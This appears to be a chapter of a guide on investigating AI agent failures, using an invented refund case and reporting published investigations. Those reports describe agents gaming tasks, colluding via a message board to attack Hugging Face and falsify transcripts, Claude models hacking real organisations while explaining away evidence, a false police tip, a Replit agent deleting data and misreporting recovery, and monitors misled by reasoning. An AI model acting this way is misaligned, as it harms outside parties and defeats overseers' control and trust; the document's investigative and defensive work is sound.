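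The experiment also shows why changing one thing at a time can miss a cause. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference until the researchers had removed several other motives. An investigator who finds no effect from a single change should therefore test it alongside other changes before ruling the factor out.

The same approach can test what a model was responding to. *Why Do Models Task Game* examined cases where models gamed a task instead of doing what the user wanted. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did so depended partly on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether partial success would earn points, which suggests its gaming was more than a crude habit. Anthropic similarly edited a transcript to test whether one of its models had really believed it was in a simulation.

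Failing to find a bad intention is weaker evidence than finding one. *Model Incrimination* found no sign that Kimi K2 Thinking believed it was going against the user's wishes when it took shortcuts, but flaws in the tests limited confidence in that result. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in models need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them. A deployer should be at least as careful before writing in an incident report that its agent deceived someone. For most business errors, it is enough to test the harmless explanation first and see how much of the failure remains.

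### Three findings in the invented refund case

The developer at the retailer restores the run at step 3 and replays it 20 times with each version of the policy. A stand-in for the refund tool still rejects refunds over €200 without approval, and a stand-in for the approver returns the recorded answer, "accepted".

| Policy returned in step 3 | Replays that paid | Plausible range for the true rate |
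|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 70% to 97% |
| Version 8 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1% to 24% |

The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so the old policy clearly made a large difference. The replays also count against the idea that the agent wanted to satisfy the customer whatever the rule, because version 8 would then hardly have reduced the payments. The retailer might have missed the difference with only one replay of each version. If the true rates are 90% and 5%, a single pair of replays has about a 14.5% chance (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) of showing no difference or a difference in the opposite direction.

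**The developer finds the old policy still in the search index.** She runs the query "return window laptop" on the copy of the index that the retailer saved on day nine. Both versions are there, and version 7 comes first. The program that publishes policies adds each new version to the index but never removes the old one. She then searches for other policies and finds more outdated versions, so the fault affects more than the returns policy.

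**The compliance officer finds that the approver saw only the agent's summary.** In the saved approval request, the agent wrote that the customer wanted a €1,840 refund for a laptop and that the return was within the window. The request has no delivery date and no policy text or link. The approver could have caught the error only by opening two other systems to check a claim that looked routine. The replays could not have revealed this, because every replay used the same recorded approval.

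**The returns manager, the domain expert, explains the one remaining payment, which the developer had attributed to chance.** She notices in that replay that the agent called the laptop "office supplies", for which version 8 still allows 30 days. She knows that the catalogue lists some laptops under office supplies because the retailer first sold them in packages for small offices. The order record at step 2 shows this category, but in the other 19 replays the agent still treated the laptop as electronics.

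The catalogue error had no visible effect on the original run because version 7 allowed 30 days for all goods. It would have begun to matter once the retailer removed the old policy, and might then have looked like a new, unrelated problem.

### The joint review

The three readers should write down their findings separately before they meet. Otherwise the developer, who usually knows the most technical detail, may present a convincing explanation first, and the others may fit their observations to it. Each finding should include the evidence for it and what would disprove it.

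The chair should be someone who didn't build the agent, doesn't manage the approvers and won't have to pay for the repairs. In the retailer's case, this could be an internal auditor or a manager from another department. The chair doesn't need to understand the code but must be willing to ask for the record behind each claim. The approver should attend part of the meeting to describe the approval screen and how many requests were waiting. Nobody should use the meeting to decide on discipline, because people who fear for their jobs will say less.

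The review should not vote on causes or blend two views into a vague sentence that everyone can accept. It should record each position, who holds it and what evidence would settle the matter. For the invented refund, the record could look like this:

| Proposed cause | Evidence | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| The publishing program leaves old policies in the index | Saved index, both sets of replays | All agree |
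| The approval request contains nothing the approver can check | Saved request | All agree that it is a weakness. The developer doubts that a hurried approver would have read more. A trial with real approvers could settle this |
| The catalogue files some laptops under office supplies | Order record, one replay | The returns manager considers it a cause, while the developer suspects chance. More replays with the category corrected could settle this |

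Testing the catalogue correction would take about 60 more replays. If correcting the category made no difference and the agent still paid in 5% of runs, the chance of at least one payment in 60 replays would be about 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Sixty replays without a payment would therefore be good evidence for the returns manager's view.

### When to stop asking why

Reviewers can stop tracing a line of causes when they reach something the deployer can change and have evidence that changing it would prevent the failure or make it much less likely. In the refund case, stopping at "the search returned version 7" would be too early, because the deployer still wouldn't know what to change. "The publishing program never removes old versions" is specific enough to act on. It may still be worth asking whether anyone is responsible for the index, but asking why the retailer grew too quickly to assign such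 responsibilities probably wouldn't lead to any changes.

Sometimes the evidence isn't enough to establish the cause. If the cause seems to lie in the model's training, the retailer can't investigate it. It should record "unknown, within the model" with the replay results and send the question to the provider. The retailer can still ask why its own controls let the error through. Recording "unknown" is better than guessing, because people will stop looking once the file contains a cause.

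The final entry should identify a cause that can be removed. "The model made a mistake" doesn't do this, and it would fit almost any agent failure. In this case it would also be misleading, because the agent applied the rule it had received, and did so again in 18 of 20 replays. When a model does go wrong with correct information, the entry should include what information it had, what it did with it, how often this happens in replays and which check failed to catch it.

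"Human error" has the same defect. Accident investigators often ask whether another competent person with the same information and workload would probably have done the same. If so, replacing or retraining the approver won't help much. The retailer could test this by showing the same request to five other approvers among their ordinary work. If four of them accept it, the cause lies in the request or the workload. If all five open the policy and refuse, the reviewers have reason to look at the original approver, but they should still check whether that person had the same training and as much time.

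## What published investigations learned from traces

The investigators in the invented refund case had one short run to explain and a model they could replay. Published investigations of real failures have covered far more material, and in one of them the investigators had no access to the main model. Two detailed examples from 2026 concern AI companies' tests of their own models' hacking skills. A smaller case from 2025 concerns a customer who lost a database while using a coding agent for ordinary work.

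### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to obtain a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting a specified software flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but many found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to find out how this happened.

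The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. The findings therefore can't show whether better monitoring would have stopped the attack.

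OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning text, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They had planned two days on site but spent six, over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back to work on gaps in the data. They mainly traced messages to the agents that had written and read them.

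Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. These agents soon worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

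This explanation depended on the reasoning text. An investigator with only the network logs might well have concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers. The reasoning also showed that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected the research to be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers.

### Gaps in the evidence

Even with OpenAI's cooperation, the record was incomplete in ways that limited the inquiry.

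| Gap | Effect on the inquiry |
|---|---|
| The transcripts had no times for single actions | The investigators had to estimate them before they could build a timeline |
| The internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents was unavailable | They could not question it or replay its runs |
| Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, and some ended early | They had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |
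| Agents also communicated elsewhere | They missed a small share of the messages |

The findings also depended on how OpenAI selected the transcripts. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, it added 1,196 from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. The investigators did not learn until then that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. They had taken it for a stage in a joint project.

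Wijk and colleagues tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious cases, but could not rule out subtler ones. Their findings about the order of events are therefore strongest where the transcripts and the message board agree.

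### Errors by the AI analysts

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol because nobody could have read all 1,300 transcripts in six days. The agents used about $400,000 worth of API credits. If each transcript had only a million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for one and 65,000 hours for all of them, and many were several times longer.

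These AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. They made errors and poor judgements that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which is what Wijk meant when he called them credulous. Wijk and colleagues warn that the examples they received may make the agents' motives look too innocent, or their teamwork too impressive.

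Sorting messages by purpose was also difficult. The classifier was especially bad at separating attempts to trick the grader from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators merged the two categories.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, since it powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have detected a lie. A different model might have been a better choice for the analysis, although it could have been just as credulous.

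Better prompts helped somewhat, but Wijk and colleagues still thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They checked samples by hand, but often couldn't interpret a short passage of reasoning without reading a lot of the surrounding text. The accounts of the agents' goals are less reliable than the counts of agents and messages.

### How independent the inquiry was

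OpenAI did not pay for the inquiry but provided the API credits for free. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in a private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used.

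The investigators state that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledge that this influenced their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

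One critic argued that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent, because OpenAI could stop the free credits or leave these investigators out of the next inquiry. That describes the incentives fairly, and "external inquiry under OpenAI's terms" would be more accurate than "independent investigation". The incentives don't show that any particular finding is wrong, but readers can't check most of the findings because they don't have the transcripts.

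### Anthropic's searches for incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its Claude models had ever reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began searching 141,006 runs on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by the time of publication, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

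All three incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.
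- An internal research model broke into unrelated systems after its own target had shut down.

The search had missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems. To publish quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

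Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. The missed case shows why these details matter, since even a large search gives little assurance if nobody knows which runs it left out.

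### From operational failure to faults in the model

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they had no internet access, and their reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed.

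One reason for the change was a comparison in which the researchers showed separate instances of the model the tool results it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context.

| Model | Evidence it described as real during the run | Same evidence described as real when shown separately |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Internal research model, while it debated the question | 31% | 66% |

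The models could evidently identify signs of the real internet, but usually explained them away during the task. The other two models rarely considered whether they were allowed to attack. The early Opus 4.6 considered that a target might be an unrelated outsider in only 1% of its reasoning passages, and questioned its own authority to attack in none. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers replayed key moments, it questioned ownership or permission in 1.5% of cases.

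The researchers also paused the transcripts and asked the models questions, and the answers depended heavily on the wording. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of cases that it was authorised to access the company's system. When the researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had no permission. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when told that the operators would not read them. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

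Replays of edited transcripts gave clearer evidence about what influenced the models' actions.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | It acted against them about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that a host was on the public internet | It never used the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
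| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, just before the next action | It stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Action against the company fell from about 69% to 23% |
| Internal model | None, from the point where it had originally stopped | It stopped in 5.5% |

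In its July diagnosis, Anthropic wrote that its newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real, and counted this among its reasons for cautious optimism. The last result undermined that reason, because the replays suggest that the model stopped largely by luck.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Biased reasoning means that a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness means that it is willing to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the bias but could not identify a single cause.

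The operational failures were still causes, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its impossible task, then tried seven more times, but a configuration error prevented it from stopping. In replays, the internal model always gave up within four turns of losing its target if the instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty. The diagnosis grew from one kind of cause to two, and fixing either would have helped.

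In the longer replays, another Claude model generated the tool results, and language models graded much of the output. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. Anthropic also examined the models' internal states and found weak hints that Mythos 5 may have had doubts it did not write down. The fourth incident received only a preliminary review.

### Monitors that believed the reasoning

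Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But those that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that a monitor flagged 1% of actions with access to the reasoning and about 50% without it.

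Access to the reasoning, by contrast, helped the monitor in the tests by Baker and colleagues, probably because those models often admitted to cheating, whereas Mythos 5 wrote a justification. A monitor should therefore judge the actions once without the reasoning and once with it, and a person should review the cases where the two verdicts differ.

Anthropic has also given METR wide access for an outside inquiry into the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR had apparently not published its findings by early November 2026. Two other METR reports from that autumn are easy to confuse with this inquiry. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The other, dated 5 November, covers Anthropic's research work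 and is separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### The milder cases of October

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further cases in which Claude acted improperly on outside websites, some run by US government agencies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the models exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed restrictions on public data. Anthropic considered these cases less severe than the earlier ones, so they don't contradict its September finding.

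In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model seemed to be writing sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change this view.

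The agent sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police had marked the tip as spam and never acted on it, but they called the delay unacceptable. Their complaint would be valid even if Anthropic is right about the model's intention, because the police received a false statement either way.

In one of the October cases, Mythos 5 was doing everyday work for a researcher at Anthropic when it found that a state agency's public dashboard gave every visitor an access token. It used a token to query the agency's database without paying the usual fee.

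### The deleted database at Replit

The best-known failure in a customer's ordinary use of an agent happened in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit, which hosts software projects, deleted Jason Lemkin's live database. Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives.

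Lemkin asked the agent what had happened and published screenshots of its answers. The agent wrote that it had panicked and run a database command without permission, and that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin then tried Replit's rollback function, which restored the data. The claim that mattered most to him was false, even though the agent's confession had sounded candid, and he could test it only by trying the rollback.

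Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. That response suggests that the system's setup contributed to the failure, since the agent could change live data while developing the application. The word "panicked" doesn't explain much. The public evidence is mostly screenshots and statements, and outsiders can't tell from these whether the instruction to make no changes was still in the agent's context when it ran the command.

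### What a deployer can use

The test with 100 random messages works just as well for a small company. The retailer in the invented refund case could pick 100 refunds at random from its payment system and look for the trace of each one. If it found all 100, the share of refunds without a trace would probably be below 3%. It should start from the payment system because a refund without a trace would never appear in a sample drawn from the trace store.

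Anthropic's second search is also a better example for a deployer to follow than its first. To find other customers affected by the old returns policy, the retailer should first use an ordinary text search to list every run that received version 7. A language model or an employee can then sort the results. A model asked to look for suspicious refunds would probably miss most of these runs, since the agent's reasoning in them looks sound.

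Traces are of limited use if nobody reads them until someone complains. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, warns that without alerts, reviews or a defined trigger, stored records may be useful only after the damage is done, as proof of what happened. The party that caused the harm may also hold the only record of it. Anthropic had transcripts of the break-ins for weeks or months before it looked at them, and the victims it reached had noticed nothing. A retailer whose agent sends messages or submits forms to other companies should regularly check a sample of those actions, because the recipients may not know an agent was involved.

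The percentages from these investigations don't apply to other settings. The models were doing hacking exercises without the safeguards normally included in the released versions, and Anthropic considers the serious misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The rate at which Mythos 5 ignored a reminder can't be used to estimate how often a returns agent will ignore a refund limit. The retailer would have to measure that in replays of its own agent.

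Most deployers also lack the investigators' access to raw reasoning and internal states, and few could spend $400,000 on analysis. But their cases are usually much smaller. Two people can read a nine-step run in full without an AI analyst to summarise it.

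## Fixing the causes, checking the fix and reporting the incident

After the joint review of the invented refund, the retailer has to repair the search index, the approval request and, if the returns manager is right, the product catalogue. The developer can't repair all of them alone, because other people run the catalogue and the policy store.

### Matching repairs to causes

Ezell and colleagues sort causes by type partly because the type shows who can act on them. The types sometimes overlap. If an agent's training rewards the wrong thing, for example, its developers could redesign the reward or define the task's goal more clearly. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to choose whichever type helps them find a fix.

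| Cause | Repair | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or wrong data | Correct the data and the process that let it go wrong | Whoever maintains the source |
| Scaffold drops or garbles information | Change the code and add an automatic check | Developer |
| Agent can do more than its task requires | Remove tools or lower limits | Manager responsible for the agent, with the compliance officer |
| Approver can't check the request | Show the evidence on the approval screen | Developer, with the approvers' manager |
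| Instructions are missing, unclear or contradictory | Rewrite them | Developer, with the domain expert |
| Model mishandles correct information in replays | Change the model or its settings, and tell the provider | Developer |
| Staff don't know the rule | Train them | Their manager |

Changing the model is a drastic fix because it can alter the agent's behaviour in every other task. It makes sense only if the model often fails in replays even when given correct information. Training the staff is a poor fix when they know the rule but can't see the facts they need to apply it.

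Cribl's *AI incidents are decision failures. Your postmortem should reflect that* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI assistant wrongly judges a surge in failed logins to be harmless. The assistant has not retrieved a related change ticket, and the analyst sees its recommendation but not the evidence. A reviewer who concluded only that the assistant was wrong might replace the model, but the new model would still lack the ticket. Cribl sells software for managing such data, but the point applies to any agent whose work a person approves.

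### The limits of a new instruction

The easiest fix is usually to add a line to the agent's instructions, such as "Always check that the policy is in force." A developer can do this in five minutes without asking another team. But the model has to apply the line correctly in every run, while a program that deletes old policies does the same thing each time.

In the invented case, the new line would probably have failed for the simpler reason that the agent had nothing to check. The sentence about 30 days that the search returned had no date or status.

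There is some evidence on how well such lines work, and it is mixed. In Anthropic's replays of its hacking incidents, a reminder of the permitted targets worked less than half as often when it came three turns before the next action instead of just before it. Standing instructions usually come much earlier than three turns before an action. In one of the experiments on silent tool failures, permission to answer "cannot be determined" prevented most of the wrong answers, but the error rate was still 18%, which few retailers would accept for refunds.

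A new line in the instructions also affects runs unrelated to the failure. Ezell and colleagues cite a May 2025 change to the instructions of xAI's Grok chatbot that directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

If an agent's instructions caused the failure, the right fix is to rewrite them. In September 2024, Anthropic instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to explain that its knowledge ended at a certain date instead of dismissing reports of recent events as rumours. Ezell and colleagues suggest that the model had been confusing users about such events. The model already had the information it needed to follow the new instruction.

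Where a failure could do serious damage, the deployer should also have a control that works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends clear instructions about the scope of a task, as well as limits on the agent's access and a way to block it quickly. The agencies advise companies to assume that advanced agents will often find and exploit mistakes in how a system is set up.

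### Other customers affected by the old policy

Before making the repairs, the retailer searches for other refunds with the same fault. Version 8 has been in force for 23 weeks, so the content of all the relevant traces still exists. The payment system lists 4,200 refunds in that period, 310 of them for electronics. The retailer paid 46 of those between day 15 and day 30 after delivery, including the €1,840 refund. The matching traces show that the agent received version 7 in all 46 runs.

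The search has to use product numbers from the returns manager, because the catalogue's "electronics" category leaves out the laptops filed under office supplies, including the one that started the investigation.

The payment date alone doesn't prove that a refund was wrong. A customer who asked on day 13 and was paid on day 16 still asked in time, and one with a faulty laptop may have legal rights that last much longer than the returns policy. The returns manager therefore reads all 46 cases and, in this invented example, finds no such exceptions.

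The retailer should let the 46 refunds stand. The customers told the truth and returned the goods, and the retailer agreed to pay them. Whether it could legally reclaim the money depends on national contract law, but even if it could, the staff time and lost goodwill would probably outweigh the amount recovered. If the refunds total €28,500 and the retailer can resell the goods for 70% of that, it has lost about €8,550. If any customer never sent the goods back, the retailer should ask for their return.

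It should treat all 46 customers alike. Reclaiming only the €1,840, because accounting happened to notice it, would be hard to defend.

The other outdated policies in the index may have done more harm. If an old delivery policy was stricter than the current one, the agent may have refused money that customers were owed. The retailer should find those customers and pay them without waiting for complaints, because many customers will not know that the agent used the wrong rule.

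The search also provides evidence about the approvals. Suppose 31 of the 46 refunds exceeded €200 and four approvers accepted all 31. Disciplining the person who took 11 seconds would achieve little, because three colleagues made the same mistake.

### The three repairs

The team that runs the policy store fixes the search index by changing the publishing program so that it removes the old version of a policy whenever it adds a new one. The team also removes the outdated policies already in the index, after confirming that the investigator has a saved copy of it. Deleting version 7 by hand would stop the present errors, but they would return when the retailer published version 9.

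The catalogue manager moves the laptops to the electronics category, then checks other products that the retailer once sold in office packages, such as monitors. The developer still suspects that the single wrong payment under version 8 happened by chance. The correction is still worth making because it takes little work and the category is wrong whether or not it misled the agent.

**The approval screen.** The developer adds the facts an approver needs to check the request:

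```
Refund         €1,840, laptop, order 48213
Delivered      24 days ago
Rule           "Electronics may be returned within 14 days."
Source         returns policy, version 8, in force
Agent's view   The return is within the window.
```

The scaffold should take the delivery date from the order system, and the clause and its version from the policy store. If the agent filled in these lines and was mistaken, the screen could support its mistake. The scaffold should also show a warning if the agent relied on a version that is no longer in force.

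Until the tests are complete, employees continue to handle refunds, as they have since day nine.

### Regression tests from the 46 runs

A regression test checks that a fault has not returned. With ordinary software, a developer can rerun the input that caused the fault and see whether the result is correct. Microsoft points out on its security website that because AI output varies, a single run proves much less. The retailer therefore needs to test many cases and run each one several times.

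The developer turns each of the 46 traces into a test. Each test uses the customer's original message and the original date, but runs the policy search on the repaired index and reads the product category from the corrected catalogue. Replaying the recorded search result would give the agent version 7 again, so the test would not check the repair. As in the earlier replays, a stand-in replaces the refund tool.

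An agent that calls the refund tool fails the test, even if an approver would have stopped the payment. Otherwise the test could miss mistakes by the agent that the approver happens to catch. The developer should also replace the customers' names and addresses with invented ones, because the retailer will want to keep the tests longer than it is allowed to keep the messages.

Before testing the repairs, the developer runs the tests on the old index and catalogue. In the earlier replays, 90% of runs with version 7 paid the refund, so about 207 of 230 runs should fail. If most runs pass, the tests are not reproducing the fault.

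The developer then runs each of the 46 tests five times on the repaired system. Suppose that none of the 230 runs fails. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n*:

```
230 independent runs     3 / 230 = 1.3%
46 independent cases     3 / 46  = 6.5%
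```

The 1.3% would be correct if the runs were independent, but five runs of one case share the same product, dates and message. An agent that handles a case correctly once will probably do so again, so the repeats add much less information than new cases would. The retailer should use 6.5%. To lower the bound to 1%, it would need about 300 different cases without an error.

Even the 6.5% figure holds only if future requests resemble these 46. All came from customers who asked between day 15 and day 30, and possibly none involved a gift, an exchange or two products in one order. The returns manager can write tests for such cases, though invented requests are often tidier than real ones.

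If a developer keeps adjusting the agent until all 46 tests pass, the agent may end up suited to those cases and no better at others. One precaution is to set ten cases aside and run them only once, at the end.

### Proper refunds and real approvers

An agent that refused every refund would pass all 46 tests. The retailer therefore also has to test that proper refunds still go through. It already has 264 electronics refunds that it did not pay between day 15 and day 30, and the returns manager can choose 46 that followed the current policy. She adds:

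- a laptop that the customer returns on day 14, the last permitted day;
- a chair that the customer returns on day 25, which version 8 still allows;
- a faulty laptop, which the agent should pass to an employee;
- a €150 refund, which should need no approval.

These tests fail if the agent refuses a proper refund or sends it to an approver unnecessarily. The retailer should report their results separately, because a single pass rate could hide a repair that stopped wrong payments by turning away honest customers.

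Replays of the agent can't test the approval screen, so the retailer tests it with people. Ten approvers each review two wrong requests on the old screen and two different ones on the new screen, mixed with ordinary requests. Half the approvers start with the new screen. If they catch 3 of 20 errors on the old screen and 15 of 20 on the new one, the new screen clearly helps. If they catch only 4 of 20 on the new one, the developer was right to doubt that hurried approvers would read more, and the retailer should consider reducing their workload.

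### What to watch after release

The retailer returns refunds to the agent in stages, perhaps starting with one in ten requests. For the first weeks, it watches:

- electronics refunds paid for requests made after day 14, counted in the payment system;
- runs in which the agent received a policy version that was not in force;
- proper refunds that the agent refused, found by checking a random sample of refusals;
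- approval times and the share of requests that approvers reject.

The old fault caused 46 wrong refunds in 23 weeks, an average of two a week. Even if the repair had changed nothing, a week without a wrong refund would occur about 14% of the time, so one such week is weak evidence that the repair worked. Four in a row would occur about 0.03% of the time if nothing had changed, and about 2% of the time if the repair had only halved the rate of wrong refunds. Four weeks at full volume is therefore a reasonable minimum before closing the incident, and weeks run on only one request in ten don't count in full.

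A wrong request that an approver rejects should also go on the list. NIST, NSA and CISA call an event a near-miss if it did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) argues that near-misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing. If approvers reject five wrong refund requests in a week, no customer receives a wrong refund, but the agent still has a fault.

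The developer should run all the tests again whenever someone changes the model, the scaffold, the instructions or the returns policy.

### Reporting duties in the EU

Legal deadlines may start running long before the repairs are finished, so the compliance officer should check them on the day of the alarm. The table shows the main EU rules. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, is the rule for banks, insurers and other financial companies.

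| Rule | Incident | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Provider, to the national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Serious incident that the deployer identifies | Deployer, to the provider first, then to any importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
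| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with one of the most capable general-purpose models | Model provider, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Company that decides how to use the data, usually the deployer | 72 hours where feasible |
| DORA, Article 19 | Major incident involving a financial company's IT | The financial company | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major and 24 hours of learning of it; further reports follow |

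The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. One of its examples of indirect harm is a wrong analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. A human decision between the agent and the harm therefore doesn't remove the duty to report. Compliance officers should check whether a final version has replaced the draft.

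The periods in Article 73 are upper limits. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and may send an incomplete report first. The 15 days can start when the deployer learns of the incident, so a deployer that waits a week to tell the provider may use up nearly half the time.

Article 73 also affects repairs. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An emergency patch could have that effect, so switching off a tool and saving a copy of the system is safer than rewriting the scaffold on the first day.

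Article 73 is in a part of the Act that generally applies from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. Reporting under it will probably begin when the postponed rules for those systems take effect, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system. Article 55 already applies to model providers.

Some providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, so Article 73 requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights for their Annex III systems. A bank that built its own credit agent could be both provider and deployer, and it might still have to report under the AI Act if the agent rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin.

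The invented refund triggers none of these duties. The agent probably isn't high-risk, and 46 overpayments are not serious harm. There is also no data breach, which under the GDPR means a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. But if the agent had emailed one customer's order and address to another, the retailer might have had to notify the privacy authority. The 72 hours would have started when the retailer became aware of the disclosure, even though it had happened nine days earlier. If the risk to the customer whose data was disclosed was high, Article 34 would have required the retailer to tell that customer as well.

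A model provider that handles data on the retailer's behalf has to tell the retailer about a breach without undue delay, but in that role it doesn't have to notify the privacy authority. Under DORA, a wrong decision by a bank's agent is not automatically an IT incident, because the law concerns events that compromise the security of the bank's systems. If the agent deleted customers' account data, that would much more clearly be an incident.

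### What the US administration asked for in October 2026

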